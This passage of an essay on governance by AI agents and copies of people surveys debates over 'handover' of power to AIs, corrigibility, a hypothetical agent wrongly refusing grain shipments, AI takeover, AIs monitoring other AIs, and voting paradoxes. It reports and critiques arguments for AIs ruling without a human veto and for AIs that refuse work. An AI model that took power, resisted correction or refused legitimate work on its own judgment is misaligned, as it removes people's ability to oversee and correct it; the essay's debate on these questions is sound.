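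Anthropic's constitution comes closest to the middle column. Claude may refuse openly, as a conscientious objector does, but should not lie, commit sabotage or try to escape in order to resist legitimate correction or shutdown. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model may have bad values without detecting them. People need to be able to correct such a model even when it is confident that they are wrong.

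*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* describes today's AIs as "humble, open-minded, cooperative, kind", and argues that a person who took over the world could be worse than an AI that did. The AIs' kindness is limited evidence of how they would act after a takeover, because they have shown it while people could still retrain them. The comparison is also less useful for a benevolent ruler than for a tyrant, because a mistaken AI would be replacing someone who mostly meant well.

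For the villages, the middle column has the best balance of risks if people can do the work that an agent refuses. If copies of one agent run everything, a refusal is much more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly decided relief grain made people lazy would stop every shipment at once. Human carters and clerks could refuse to seize a harvest and could also deliver grain when the agents would not, so keeping some of them would protect the villages from both mistakes.

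### The case for handing over decisions

Bentham's Bulldog goes further and wants to put morally reflective AIs in charge, with no ruler above them. He thinks they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. He points out that nearly every past society committed terrible wrongs that it considered normal, and doubts that the present one is an exception. AIs that examine moral arguments carefully might notice such wrongs, as they might notice the ruler's prejudice against the minority language.

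He sets six conditions. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, and they must be good at moral philosophy. They must be willing to revise their values, but have stable preferences that change only for good reasons. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and must first have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as when running a company. If the handover comes early, he also wants people to have a legal process for taking power back.

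The essayist Scott Alexander defended a similar idea in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes his distinction between successionists, who want AI to replace people as rulers of the Earth even at people's expense, and handoverists, who want what is best for people and think that putting AIs in charge may achieve this. Alexander sketches five versions of handoverism and calls the last one "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a passage in which Alexander imagines a godlike AI that people have found to be fully aligned, and asks why they should not tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

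Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Testing for philosophical skill is especially hard because philosophers disagree about the answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best people. These philosophers could judge whether an AI argues well, but it might argue well for a false conclusion. He also requires the AIs to hold some views that people reject, which makes the problem worse because the examiners may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar view is true or mistaken.

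He opposes a permanent human veto on the AIs' decisions, because letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve Carlsen's play. In chess, though, the rules determine who has won, and Carlsen wants the same result as the amateur on his side. Villagers who veto a dam may have different aims from the AI, and they would have to live beside the dam. The legal process for taking power back would also be of little use if the AIs ran the courts and the army and did not want to give them up. They could lift that limit whenever they liked, just as Hobbes's sovereign could release himself from a promise.

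Teslo also asks what part most people's consent would play. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters in a representative democracy already let politicians decide for them. But voters choose those politicians and can dismiss them at the next election. He also suggests a compromise in which people would keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. That would answer much of the objection, as long as the AIs still respected the boundary once they were far more powerful than the people inside it.

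Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, rejects the idea that any single force could rightly hold authority over everyone. He sees each person as a coalition of competing wills, without one coherent set of wishes that an AI could carry out. In his view "a permanent peace means permanent losers", who are right to resist. This also applies to rule by copies, since they would make one will's victory within the ruler's mind permanent. A morally reflective AI might keep changing its mind, but the losers would still depend on it to do so.

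### What the developers want

Developers decide which agents people could hand power to, so their plans matter. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies supports some version of handover, and that support is higher among people in core roles at the companies. OpenAI executive Dean Ball said that many in the industry accept the prospect because they think it is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

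Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in November that he wants to surrender human free will to AI. In his reply, quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he wrote that "legitimate democratic processes" must govern AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and the statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. The public cannot know for certain what executives intend, which is a reason to want checks that do not depend on their intentions.

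In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve.

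*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, to use well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and keep people in control. Mowshowitz doubts that such plans are stable. Barak's would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set it. Mowshowitz considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad as handing control to AIs, except not building superintelligent AI.

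Copies that are no more capable than their originals avoid part of this problem. People can understand and reverse a copy's ruling on 20 sacks of grain, so the villages do not have to choose between obeying one ruler and being ruled by a superintelligence.

### Copying many people

Developers could instead copy a thousand people and let the copies govern together, so that one person's prejudice would have much less influence. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a majority can be right more often than its members. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and judge independently, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 exact copies of one of them is right 60 per cent of the time. But if a widely shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the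 time.

If the ruler chooses the people to be copied, they may all be the ruler's friends, so a lottery is safer. If speakers of the minority language make up 5 per cent of the country, a random draw of a thousand people would usually include between 36 and 64 of them. They would still lose most votes, and if panels of nine settled the petitions, about 63 per cent of panels would have no minority member. The minority therefore needs rights that a majority of copies cannot remove, as well as seats.

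Current AI copies capture so little of what is distinctive in people's views that an assembly of a thousand copies might look diverse but vote like one average person. The people copied could at least check their own copies. If each person read 30 of their copy's votes a year, together they would check 30,000, a hundred times as many as in the ruler's audit.

Living people could also keep the final say. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people in Ireland recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. An assembly of copies could likewise narrow thousands of questions to a few for the public to decide.

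Seats could instead go to moral theories. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that after careful reflection, half of humanity would judge a population by its total welfare, 30 per cent would see no reason to create extra happy people, and 20 per cent would count a new life as good only if its welfare exceeded a certain level. If there are no moral facts to discover, an AI would decide as a parliament with those proportions might. But nobody can observe what people would believe after such reflection, so whoever predicts those beliefs decides how many seats each theory gets.

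If each copy had its own vote, someone with enough computers could win an election by making more copies. One vote for each living person would prevent this, but it would exclude copies that might have interests of their own. Bentham's Bulldog would give political rights to digital minds with morally important interests, and expects that these minds would eventually make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them.

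An assembly can also fail to reach a stable decision, for example when three equal groups disagree about the dam that floods a village to water the palace gardens.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | Remove it | Lower it | Keep it |
| Engineers | Lower it | Keep it | Remove it |
| Gardeners | Keep it | Remove it | Lower it |

Two groups prefer removing the dam to lowering it, two prefer lowering it to keeping it, and two prefer keeping it to removing it. Whatever the assembly chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If it first votes between lowering and keeping the dam, lowering wins but then loses to removal. If it starts with removal against lowering, removal wins but then loses to keeping the dam. A ruler who sets the order of the votes can therefore keep the dam, even though every copy votes as its original would.
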